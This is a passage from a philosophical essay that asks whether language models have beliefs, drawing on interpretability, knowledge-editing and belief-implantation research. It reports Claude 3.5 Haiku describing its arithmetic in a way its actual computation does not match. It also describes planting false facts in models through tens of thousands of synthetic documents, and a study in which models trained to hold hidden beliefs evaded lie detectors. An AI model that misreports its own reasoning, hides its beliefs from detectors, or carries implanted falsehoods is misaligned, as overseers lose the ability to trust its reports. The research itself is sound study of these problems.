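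It is less clear what such a state is about. Shai and colleagues point out that infinitely many hidden Markov models can produce exactly the same symbols, and they expect a network to represent the smallest one. All of these models give the same probabilities for future symbols. So when the network's probability for A rises to 0.82, we can say that it has become more confident that the neighbour is at home, or only that it expects more lit windows. The training data can't show which description is right. *Simplex Progress Report July 2025* (2025), from a research group that includes Shai, complicates the question further by extending the theory to sources whose belief states are something closer to the states of quantum mechanics, rather than ordinary probabilities over hidden states.

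A list of probabilities also has no sentence-like parts. Someone who becomes fairly sure that her neighbour is at home can combine that thought with another, that if the neighbour is at home then the neighbour has the parcel, and go next door. The inferential schema relies on reusing one thought as part of another, but no part of the list 0.82, 0.18 is reused in this way. In the small networks, the rule that A usually produces 1 is built into the weights, like the rules of Othello in Othello-GPT.

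The full-scale models' weights did not change while they read the letters, so whatever they learned about how a new source behaves must be in their activations. A record there that A usually produces F would be something like a conditional belief. Balcells and colleagues looked for the models' probabilities over the hidden states, not for a record of the rules, so no one knows whether these models have such a record or whether it could be edited separately.

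The evidence on functional discreteness is more favorable. Jerpelea describes a 2026 experiment in which Shai and colleagues trained transformers on several independent sources at once. The networks represented a separate set of probabilities for each source, in almost perpendicular directions of the activations, so it should be possible to change one set without changing the others.

### Is Bayesian updating a folk pattern?

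A defender of the third condition can say that everyone relies on a rough version of Bayes' rule. We expect people to become more confident that it will rain when they see dark clouds, and less sure where their car keys are a week after last seeing them. These are the observer's two steps without the numbers. Folk psychology also allows for degrees of belief, as when we say that someone is fairly sure of the way. Decision theory, which Fodor expected a psychology of action to respect, normally uses degrees of belief too. On this view, the exact rule is an idealization, like a frictionless surface in physics, and a system that comes close to it satisfies a familiar generalization unusually well.

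A critic will answer that Bayes' rule is a standard for how people should revise their opinions, whereas the third condition concerns how they actually do. Common sense lets us predict that the dark window will make you doubt that your neighbour is at home, but not whether your confidence will be 22% or 35%. Many other rules would fit that prediction equally well, including, at least over short runs, the faulty sum that attention computes. Matching the exact Bayesian figure is therefore no extra evidence of folk-psychological reasoning. Besides, few people think that an e-mail filter has beliefs, even when it uses Bayes' rule to identify spam.

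The critic is right about the exact figure, but the general pattern is part of folk psychology. Roughly, *if x thinks E is more likely if P is true than if P is false, and x learns that E, then, other things being equal, x becomes more confident that P.* Filters and small transformers conform to this pattern within one narrow subject, much as the visual system does, but the third condition requires it to hold whatever P and E are about.

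The experiment by Imran and colleagues comes closest to testing that. In the two largest models they list, with 12 and 15 billion parameters, the odds moved in the direction implied by the model's own judgments in 74% and 76% of cases, compared with about 50% by chance. Some of the failures must be cases where the evidence hardly favoured either side. Even so, if a person's confidence moved the wrong way about a quarter of the time, we would want to know what was interfering.

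## Three traced computations: a capital city, a sum and a rhyme

Comparing a model's probabilities before and after it sees some evidence shows the result of an inference, but not the steps that led to it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a method for tracing those steps. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in October 2024, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They found that the model names a state capital by steps a geography student would recognize, adds two numbers by a method that isn't taught in schools, and picks a rhyme before writing the line that leads to it.

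### How to trace a computation

A single neuron in a language model usually responds to many unrelated things, so a list of active neurons explains little. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a second network to imitate part of the model. Most of its units, called features, are inactive at any moment, and an active one often corresponds to something a person can name, such as Texas or "a number ending in 9". The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features. For a given prompt, the researchers compute how much each active feature raises or lowers the activity of later ones, discard the weak links, and draw the rest as an attribution graph, a diagram of the route from prompt to answer. The graph describes the imitation, not the original model, so they suppress or add features in the original to see whether its answer changes as the graph predicts.

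This method misses a lot. The best imitation of a small test model predicted the same next word as the original on only half of a set of fairly hard prompts. Researchers can correct the difference for each prompt, but they can't interpret the correction. Discarding weak links typically removes nine-tenths of the features in a graph, along with about a fifth of the behaviour it explained. The method also doesn't explain why the model attends to some earlier words and not others. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. Their examples show that the model can work in a certain way on a certain prompt, but not how often it does. Neuronpedia, a platform for this kind of research, reports that people from five organizations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have replicated and extended the work.

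### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to favour "Austin". This suggests that the model didn't just recall a memorized sentence, although a shortcut that skipped the Texas step also operated.

Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features that promote naming a capital made it continue with something that wasn't a capital. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

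Someone who believes that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin will, other things being equal, believe that the capital of the state containing Dallas is Austin. The model goes through the same intermediate step, and changing that step affects its answer as a change of mind about Dallas would affect a person's. The parts of the inference are also functionally discrete. Suppressing "Dallas" barely affected the features for naming a capital, and suppressing "capital" barely affected those for Texas. Ramsey and colleagues said it made no sense to ask which stored proposition had produced an output of Network A. Here the question does make sense. The model, like Inspector Clouseau, had more than one way to reach its conclusion, but the swap shows that the route through Texas had enough influence to change the answer.

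The match is incomplete in two ways. First, the Texas features stand for Texas, whereas a belief has a content that can be true or false. This is perhaps a small problem, since the features are active in response to "the state containing Dallas", and their activity there can be accurate or inaccurate much as a belief can. The second premise is a bigger problem, because no state in the graph means that the capital of Texas is Austin. That information is in the connections between features. Fodor's theory allows a thinker to follow a rule without representing it, but then the step from Texas to Austin is the operation of a rule and not an inference from a second belief.

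The parts of these computations can at least be recombined, as the inferential schema requires. In another experiment, Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found that the three prompts shared many features. They could change "opposite" to "synonym", "small" to "hot", or one language to another without changing the other two parts. Features from an English prompt also worked in the French and Chinese prompts, although the change from "opposite" to "synonym" required about six times the natural level of activity.

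### Two facts learned separately

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) tested how reliably models combine two facts without writing out their reasoning. To complete a prompt such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", a model must first identify Stevie Wonder. For certain types of question, they found strong evidence of both steps in more than 80% of the prompts. On average, however, the evidence was substantial only for the first step. Larger models were better only at the first step.

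Questions about real people can make models look more capable of inference than they are. Asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, a model may answer "the United States" because her name often appeared near the country's in its training data. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues dealt with this by excluding questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training.

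In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) trained four models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts about 693 fictional couples. One document might convey that Russ is married to Hay, and another that Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 couples, the training data also included a question that combined the two facts, such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", with its answer. For the other 243, it included only the separate facts. The models learned the separate facts and usually combined them correctly when they could write out the steps, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

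A person who knows whom Russ married and where she was born may occasionally fail to put the two together, but not every time someone asks directly. Transformers pass information through their layers in a fixed order, which may explain the model's failures. If the model stores Hay's birthplace in an earlier layer than Russ's marriage, then by the time it has identified Hay it can no longer look up her birthplace. The failures would then not count against the claim that the model reasons as folk psychology says, just as a dammed river that doesn't erode its bank doesn't count against the rule that rivers erode their banks.

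The order of storage is not the only obstacle. If it were, the models should get about half of the answers right, because about half of the facts should be in the right order by luck. Balesni and colleagues also forced Llama 3 to store the marriages in its earlier layers and the birthplaces in later ones, and it still failed to combine them.

But the same kinds of model succeeded when both facts appeared in one training document or in the prompt. They also often succeeded when only one fact was invented. After learning that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, a model could often name the creator of Kevin's favourite programming language. Having the premises in the prompt doesn't guarantee success. In *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave models arguments such as "Socrates is human, humans are mortal, therefore Socrates is mortal".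 Models could draw the conclusion, but they tended to guess at random when the prompt also contained distracting premises. A three-layer transformer trained on such arguments also guessed at first, then abruptly reached 100% accuracy.

Newer models do much better on real facts than the models of 2024 did. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) report in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 gets nearly all of their 50 two-step questions right without writing anything out. This doesn't overturn the result about Russ and Hay, because the facts in these questions may well have appeared together in the training data.

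### Learning a fact in one direction

The other well-known limit concerns a simpler inference. If Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*, then the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, made up such facts, wrote each one in 30 ways that kept the name and description in the same order, and trained GPT-3 on them. Given the description, the model supplied the name 96.7% of the time if the description had come first in training, but about 0% of the time if the name had come first.

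Human memory also depends on direction, which is why the alphabet is harder to recite backwards. But a person who can't recall the composer's name would probably still pick it out of a list. GPT-3 gave the correct name no higher probability than a random name, so the training seems to have taught it nothing it could use in the other direction.

Berglund and colleagues found a milder version of the problem with real people. GPT-4 correctly named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but failed to name Tom Cruise as her son. This comparison is less certain, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what the training data contained, and OpenAI may have trained the model not to discuss private individuals.

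The failure depends partly on how researchers train a model. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which has a different training objective from Llama, reached about 80% accuracy on one reversed task where Llama scored 0%. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues found in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) that the problem persists after training on trillions of words, because most facts are rare and appear in only one order. Adding reversed text to the training data helped considerably. All these figures come from models from 2024 or earlier, so they are poor evidence of how often current models fail.

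GPT-4 reversed the statement easily when the original was in the prompt. Similarly, in the Russ and Hay example, the models draw the ordinary conclusion when both facts are in the text they are processing, but fail when they learned the facts separately in training. So the inferential generalization fits a model's activations much better than it fits what is stored in its weights. For people, it is supposed to hold both for what they are currently thinking about and for what they remember. Someone who learned last year that Hay was born in Showing, and hears today that Russ has married her, can work out where Russ's wife comes from without rereading anything.

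### Adding 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by two routes at once. In the approximate route, features for "a number near 36" and "a number near 60" activate a feature for "the sum is near 92". The other route deals only with the last digit. A feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activates a feature for "the sum ends in 5". Together, the two results give the model's answer, 95, which is the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

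Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens, but the graph contains no carrying. The researchers explain the mismatch by pointing out that the model learned to explain sums from explanations in its training data, and learned to do sums by a separate process.

People also give textbook accounts of things they did another way, so the mismatch doesn't show that the model fails the third condition. It does weaken Cappelen and Dever's case for settling these questions by conversation, because a user who asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it adds would get a detailed, familiar description of a process that the researchers did not find.

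The feature for 6 plus 9 has a range of uses. It is active when the model reads a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* and has to predict the year, 1995. The journal first appeared in 1960, so volume 36 belongs to the year 1959 + 36. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the model predicted 1998. The feature also helps with a column of costs in a table and with the times of astronomical observations. The feature is more flexible than Othello-GPT's record of the board, but it is still used only for sums.

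### Addition on a circle

A much smaller network shows more clearly how much a successful method can differ from a familiar one. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, in which numbers wrap around from 112 to 0 like the hours on a clock. For example, 100 + 50 = 37, because 150 is 113 + 37. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. The network first memorized these and did badly on the rest. Its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the data.

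Inside, the network turns each number into an angle. For a frequency *k*, the number *a* becomes *k* × *a*/113 of a full turn. To add two numbers, the network adds their angles using a formula from school trigonometry, in which *w* = 2π*k*/113:

*cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)*

It then gives every possible answer *c* a score of *cos(w(a + b − c))*, which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer.

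Take 100 + 50 at frequency 14. The number 100 becomes 1,400/113 turns, which leaves 44/113 of a turn, or 140°, once the complete turns are dropped. Similarly, 50 becomes 22/113 of a turn, or 70°. Together they make 66/113 of a turn, or 210°. The number 37 sits at exactly the same place, so its score is 1. But 45 sits at 65/113 of a turn, only 3° away, and scores almost as much. The network avoids the confusion by using five frequencies and adding up the scores. With equal weights, which is a simplification, the totals are far apart:

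| Frequency | Score for 37 | Score for 45 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 1.00 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1.00 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5.00 | 1.40 |

The evidence that the network works this way is unusually good. Accuracy fell to chance when Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies, but when they instead removed all the others, the network did slightly better than the intact network.

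Goldstein and Levinstein's own example is therefore the clearest case against inferring familiar patterns of reasoning from success. The network learned a general method, as they say, and almost never makes a mistake. But no one looking only at its answers could tell whether it counted around a clock face, subtracted 113 from an ordinary sum, or rotated points on a circle. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews findings that even networks trained on the same sums can learn qualitatively different mechanisms when researchers change the training settings.

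Multiplication gives similar results. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that a transformer trained to multiply on a clock converts the numbers into exponents and adds them. On a clock with seven hours, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. People multiplied this way for centuries with logarithm tables and slide rules, so a method that looks alien in a network may have a human precedent. However, few of those people would have said that they naturally multiply this way.

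### Whether people add by folk psychology

Human arithmetic doesn't fit the folk picture very well either. When an adult is asked for 6 + 9, "15" simply comes to her. The folk explanation is that she knows the answer, and it doesn't cover how her brain supplies it. Folk psychology does predict that if she believes there are 36 chairs in one room and 59 in the next, and wonders how many there are altogether, she will probably come to believe that there are 95. Claude 3.5 Haiku would conform to that generalization whichever way it did the sum, and Egan's minimalist view of folk psychology requires nothing more.

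This is a strong reply, and it shows that strange machinery does not by itself count against the third condition. But if folk psychology does not cover what happens within a step, every method of adding correctly would pass, so success at sums can't be evidence that a system reasons in the folk way. The test is instead whether the sum can follow from beliefs about chairs and then lead to other beliefs, such as that there are enough for the wedding. The network that adds on a circle has no states about chairs or weddings, but Claude 3.5 Haiku can at least use its sums in various contexts.

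The reply also applies only to steps that people take without thinking. When someone works out a longer calculation, folk psychology does include intermediate thoughts, and a model may have these even if it does each addition in a peculiar way. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, and it immediately gave the correct answer, 49. Inside the model, 21 became prominent first, then 42, and 49 only in the last layers.

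### A rabbit at the end of the line

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to improvise, looking for a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. The features influenced the last word and also the choice of "like", since a comparison is a convenient way to get from hunger to a rabbit. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model worded the line differently so that it led to "habit".

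Lindsey and colleagues then added features for either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems. In 70% of cases, the model ended its line with the added word and wrote the rest of the line to fit it. The researchers found signs of a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model sometimes doesn't plan the word or the method sometimes fails to detect the plan.

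This is closer to practical reasoning than the chess engine Leela's look-ahead, because the researchers could change the planned word on its own, and the model then wrote a different line to end on the new word. A person who wants to end a line on "green" and thinks that mentioning a meadow would let her do so behaves in much the same way.

The planned word could also be a prediction. A model trained to predict text may represent "rabbit" because the line is likely to end that way, and may then choose words that are probable given that ending. A desire to end on "rabbit" would produce the same line as an expectation of doing so. The two differ when there is an obstacle, because someone who wants an outcome looks for another way to get it, whereas someone who only expects it stops expecting it. The experiments did not test for this difference.

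One of the poems began, "The silver moon casts its gentle light". After the researchers added "green" to the model's activations, it wrote, "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which does not rhyme. A poet chooses the last word for the sake of the rhyme, and would drop it on noticing that it didn't rhyme. The model still ended its line with "green", which defeated the purpose of planning a last word. The researchers did force the word into the activations, and a person under a similar compulsion might write the same bad couplet. Still, the edit shows a state that guides the choice of means, and gives no sign of a further desire that the state serves.

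### Words the model could say

The features in these examples came from an imitation of the model. Gurnee and colleagues use a more direct method on newer Claude models. For every word in a model's vocabulary, they find the direction in its activations that makes the model more likely to say that word, now or later. They measure this by making a small change to the activations at one layer, seeing how it affects the final layer, and averaging over 1,000 texts:

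*J(l) = E[∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t)]*

Here *h(l, t)* is the list of activations at layer *l* and position *t*, and *t′* is the same position or any later one. Averaging separates words that happen to come next from words that the model is generally ready to use. About 25 words of the second kind are active at a time, and they account for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations. Gurnee and colleagues call this part of the activations the J-space.

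Gurnee and colleagues compare it to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists believe makes information available for report and reasoning in the brain. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) discuss the comparison in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experiences, and the third condition doesn't require any.

Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. The word "spider" is active in its middle layers, although it appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", the answer became 6. In a couplet, replacing the planned rhyme "fight" with "light" changed "coming fight" to "morning light", so the edit also changed the word before the rhyme. Across the 50 two-step questions, replacing the unstated middle term produced the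 answer that fit the new term in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Perhaps the direction for "ant" already contains a little of "6", and the edit inserted the answer directly. To check, Gurnee and colleagues also exchanged the answers. Exchanging the middle terms took effect earlier than exchanging the answers, by about 17% of the model's depth, as expected if the model uses the middle term to find the answer. To test whether the small part of the activations in the J-space produces the effect, they took 90 questions and split the model's representation of the middle term into the part inside the J-space and the much larger remainder. Exchanging the J-space part changed the answer in 61% of trials, and exchanging the remainder changed it in 28%. When they held the relevant words in the J-space fixed, exchanging the remainder changed the answer in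 6% of trials.

The most useful experiment for the third condition tested whether a model uses a single state for several purposes. When the researchers replaced the state for "France" with the one for "China", the model gave China's capital, language or continent, depending on the question. This is the closest result in these experiments to what Stich calls inferential promiscuity. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the exchange succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and worst for numbers, which the model may handle elsewhere.

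Stich's other mark of belief was that people can report what they believe, and the two marks seem to occur together in the model. Gurnee and colleagues showed Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and exchanged "Spanish" for "French" inside the model. When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when it only had to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish, and it still detected when a French sentence interrupted the text. So the model has information about the language that guides its writing and that the edit didn't change, much like a person's stored rules of grammar.

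Removing the ten most active words at each position across a wide band of layers reduced accuracy on the two-step questions from nearly perfect to nearly zero. The model still judged whether reviews were positive and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. It also kept much more of its ability to solve maths problems when it could write out the steps.

This evidence supports the inferential reading better than anything found in Othello-GPT or in the networks trained on hidden processes. But the researchers mostly manipulated single words, and having "France" in mind does not amount to believing something about France.

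In a last experiment, on action, the prompt gave the model a record of past choices between A and B, ending in A, and said that the latest outcome had made it either happy or sad. It also told the model to consider whether to repeat the choice or switch. After "happy", words such as "repeat" became active and the model chose A, while after "sad", words such as "switch" became active and it chose B. Exchanging these words reversed the choice in both cases. The model's plan therefore caused its action, as the practical generalization requires. But the prompt had supplied the feeling and the two options, and the researchers edited only the plan. To find a desire, they would have had to change the desire and see the plan change with it.

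## Implanted facts: whether a new belief spreads to inference and action

Swapping one word for another inside a model affects only a single prompt. To test for beliefs that last, researchers change what a model has stored and look for changes elsewhere. They first need a standard for what counts as a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four requirements for an internal state, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

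- *Accuracy:* The state should usually be right where the model ought to know the truth, for example about whether Paris is the capital of France.
- *Coherence:* The state should respect logic and survive rephrasing, so a model that accepts "the cup is to the right of the dog" should also accept "the dog is to the left of the cup".
- *Uniformity:* The state should take the same form for every subject, so that a probe trained on sentences about cities also works on sentences about numbers.
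- *Use:* The model should rely on the state, so that if researchers change "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false inside it, it stops recommending an umbrella for a wet day.

A probe can test the first three standards by reading activations. But Fodor's third condition concerns what a belief leads to, and only the standard of use covers that. The more direct test is to change the belief and see whether the conclusions and choices that depend on it also change, while the others stay the same.

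Herrmann and Levinstein warn that it is hard to test whether a model uses a belief. True beliefs would help both a model that aims to inform and one that aims to deceive, but the two would say quite different things. So the effect of a changed belief depends partly on the model's goals, as it does in people.

### Do models mark statements as true?

If a model had a single internal mark for everything it takes to be true, it would have something like Fodor's belief box, and a probe could use the mark to identify the model's beliefs. Azaria and Mitchell looked for such a mark in 2023. According to *Truth is Universal* (2024), they gave a language model true and false sentences one at a time and trained a probe to tell them apart. Burns and colleagues tried to find one without labelled examples, by searching the activations for a pattern that behaves as truth does, for instance by taking opposite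 values for a sentence and its negation.

In an earlier paper, Levinstein and Herrmann found that neither method handled negation. Azaria and Mitchell's sentences included "Penguins can fly" but not "Penguins cannot fly". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes had some training on other negated sentences. They argued that in any usable set of examples, truth coincides with many other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being believed by most Westerners. A probe may therefore have detected one of these properties rather than truth.

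Others were more optimistic. *Truth is Universal* treats the success of simple linear classifiers as compelling evidence that models represent truthfulness. Marks and Tegmark found a candidate direction for truth, and shifting a model's activations along it changed whether the model labeled statements true or false. But the direction seemed to differ between positive and negative statements about the same cities, which counts against uniformity.

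*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling knowledge, not whether what it says is true. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues had three models play characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists, and collected 8,916 of their answers. Many of the eight probes they tested failed to pick out the falsehoods, especially when the true and false answers came from the same character.

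Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs that contradict what they say, and used the models' written reasoning to confirm those beliefs. Detectors based on activations had done reasonably well at catching models told to lie, and better on more capable models, but they did much worse on these 13. A detector that used the written reasoning was right 82% of the time (averaged over lies and honest answers), though partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that showed up in that reasoning. Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

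This is a problem for anyone who wants to list a model's beliefs, but less of a problem for the third condition. A belief about umbrellas and a belief about prime numbers could play the same causal role without sharing a label that a simple probe can find.

### Rewriting one fact in the weights

In 2022, Meng and colleagues published ROME, a method for changing a single fact in a model's weights. It relies on the observation that part of each layer works roughly like a lookup table. A pattern of activations that stands for the Louvre goes in, and a pattern that carries information about the Louvre comes out. If *W* is the grid of weights that does this, ROME replaces it with

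*W′ = W + abᵀ*

where *a* and *b* are single lists of numbers. For an input *k*, the output changes by *a* multiplied by *b·k*, which is large when *k* resembles *b* and zero when the two are unrelated. With the right lists, the model places the Louvre in Rome, and inputs that have little in common with the Louvre give almost the same output as before.

Researchers used to judge such edits by whether the model repeated the new fact in different wordings and left unrelated facts alone. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, asked whether the consequences of the fact changed too. One of their examples gives the musician Prince an invented sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. Anyone who believed this should also change her answers to three other questions:

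1. Who is a sibling of Nicholas Carminowe? (Prince.)
2. What do Prince's siblings do for a living? (The answer now includes Carminowe's profession.)
3. Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? (Prince founded it, so they now include Carminowe.)

She should not change her mind about who Prince's mother is. Cohen and colleagues generated thousands of edits with questions of each type. They counted only edits that had worked when they asked about the new fact directly, and only questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit. The table gives average accuracy for GPT-2, a model from 2019, after edits by ROME, by MEMIT (an extension of ROME for changing many facts at once) and by MEND (which trains a second network to work out the edit):

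| Type of question | ROME | MEMIT | MEND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical consequence (Carminowe's sibling) | 26.5% | 29.0% | 39.1% |
| Combined with a fact about the new sibling (his profession) | 37.9% | 35.3% | 17.0% |
| Combined with a fact about something else (the record label) | 37.7% | 39.1% | 13.6% |
| Should stay the same (Prince's mother) | 37.6% | 39.1% | 34.4% |

Most consequences of the edits did not follow, and most of the neighbouring facts that should have stayed the same came out wrong. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 failures of ROME on LLaMA, a larger model, and found that it gave the original answer in only about a fifth of them. In the rest, it said something like "unknown" or gave a wrong or irrelevant answer, so the old belief had not simply survived.

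Edited models did well on questions that used another name for the same subject, with accuracy of at least 86.8% in every setting. Edits to "Prince", for example, also applied to "Prince Roger Nelson". So the edit attached to the person and not just to the word, but it rarely combined with the model's other information about him. Famous subjects were especially difficult. In one model, ROME got 53.8% of the logical consequences right for randomly chosen facts but only 5.5% for facts about popular subjects, perhaps because so many other facts depend on them.

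*The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty, cites later work by Meng and colleagues as evidence that once a model encodes a fact, it recalls and uses it consistently across prompts. It also reports that larger models pass consistency checks on their beliefs more often. The models here did not use their edited facts consistently, though models may do so with facts learned in ordinary training. On the inferential reading, "Nicholas Carminowe is Prince's sibling" is not a belief in the edited GPT-2, because almost nothing follows from it. The models are old, and larger ones did better, but researchers were still working on the problem in 2026 (*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*).

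The failure may be due to the method rather than the models. People don't acquire beliefs by having a few connections in their brains rewritten, and someone given a belief that way might well fail to draw its consequences too.

### Thousands of invented documents

A method closer to the way models normally learn is to train them on many documents that take the new fact for granted. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared this with weight editing and with simply putting the fact in the prompt. They used 24 false facts of four kinds:

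- *events after the model's training data ends:* Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025
- *earlier events:* the golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf tour in 2022
- *subtle falsehoods:* Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air
- *blatant falsehoods:* gravity weakens with the cube of the distance

For the first method, another model wrote 20 prompts, each as persuasive as possible, and the researchers used the best one for each fact. For the second, they split each fact into single-sentence claims and applied AlphaEdit, a recent editing method related to ROME. For the third, a model generated 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. The researchers trained Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model, on these documents and 40,000 ordinary web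 pages.

They then set tasks that depended on the fact without mentioning it. If a model believed that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, the belief should affect the code it writes for a smart oven, its safety advice for a commercial kitchen, and its estimate of what bakeries spend on equipment maintenance, since hotter ovens wear out sooner. Another language model judged whether each response fitted the false fact or the true one, and the researchers discarded the unclear cases.

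Prompting and document training both passed this test for most facts, while AlphaEdit largely failed it. One invented fact was that a Dr Elena Marconi had discovered in 2018 that traders unconsciously favour prices related to the Fibonacci sequence. A user asked whether finance students should take courses in psychology and neuroscience. The model trained on documents said they should and cited Marconi, and the prompted model gave nearly the same answer. The model edited with AlphaEdit recommended a balance of subjects and didn't mention the discovery.

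Some effects were only distantly related to the implanted fact. The false law of gravity changed a model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Training on English documents also changed answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, so the models had learned more than English phrases.

The blatant falsehoods spread least reliably to practical tasks. The plausibility the original model assigned to a false fact predicted how well training implanted it, explaining roughly 60% of the variation on most measures. This supports the comparison with belief, because people also resist claims that conflict with much of what they already believe. Another study, *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, trained models on liberal or conservative conversations. The effect was weaker on questions further from the training topics, but the training still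 influenced results on a later task that tested for gender bias.

It is less certain that the models inferred the distant consequences. The description used to generate the 40,000 documents included supporting reasons and possible implications, so some documents may have stated the conclusions the models were tested on. Slocum and colleagues found that training on paraphrases of a single description worked about as well as training on varied documents for direct questions, but much less well for questions about distant consequences. They take this to show that variety forces a model to integrate the fact with its other knowledge. It could also mean that varied documents state more of the answers. To decide between these explanations, researchers would have to remove every document that mentions a particular consequence, such as the wear on ovens, and check whether a model trained on the rest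 still takes it into account.

### Arguing with the model

A person who really believes something doesn't usually drop it because someone tells her to think harder. Slocum and colleagues told each model that its recent training had included something false, and to answer from common sense and first principles. One implanted fact was that Kansas voters passed a constitutional amendment removing abortion protections in August 2022, which they actually rejected. The model trained on documents still answered that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%. The prompted model and the model edited with AlphaEdit correctly answered that it had failed.

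Document-trained models kept most of their implanted beliefs through four rounds of debate with another model that pointed out contradictions, whereas prompted models often abandoned theirs. Extra time to think made little difference. In tests on Qwen3-32B, which reasons in writing before it answers, the reasoning switched between the false fact and the true one in at most about 10% of cases.

Ordinary beliefs are also supposed to respond to evidence, so the models' resistance to argument makes their attitude more like belief only in some respects. Many of the models did change their answers when a simulated web search returned a detailed account that contradicted the implanted fact. But the original model, which had no implanted facts, was also swayed by search results that supported a falsehood. A person with good grounds for her opinion would be harder to persuade with such results.

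Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every training document stating that it was synthetic and designed to make language models believe something false. In another version, the notice explained which parts were untrue. Neither notice had much effect on what the models came to believe, except when the falsehoods were blatant. Yet the models easily noticed the warning when asked whether such documents were trustworthy. Whether the documents cited respected institutions or invented ones also made little difference to what the models believed.

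According to folk psychology, someone who reads a claim and knows that it was made up will not, other things being equal, come to believe it. If training is a kind of reading, these models violate that generalization thousands of times. A defender of folk psychology can reply that training is closer to a drug than to reading, because it alters the weights directly, and that folk psychology was never meant to predict the effects of drugs. This reply is reasonable, but it implies that the ordinary generalizations about learning from testimony do not apply to how a language model acquires most of its beliefs. They could still apply to what the model reads in a prompt.

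### From answers to choices

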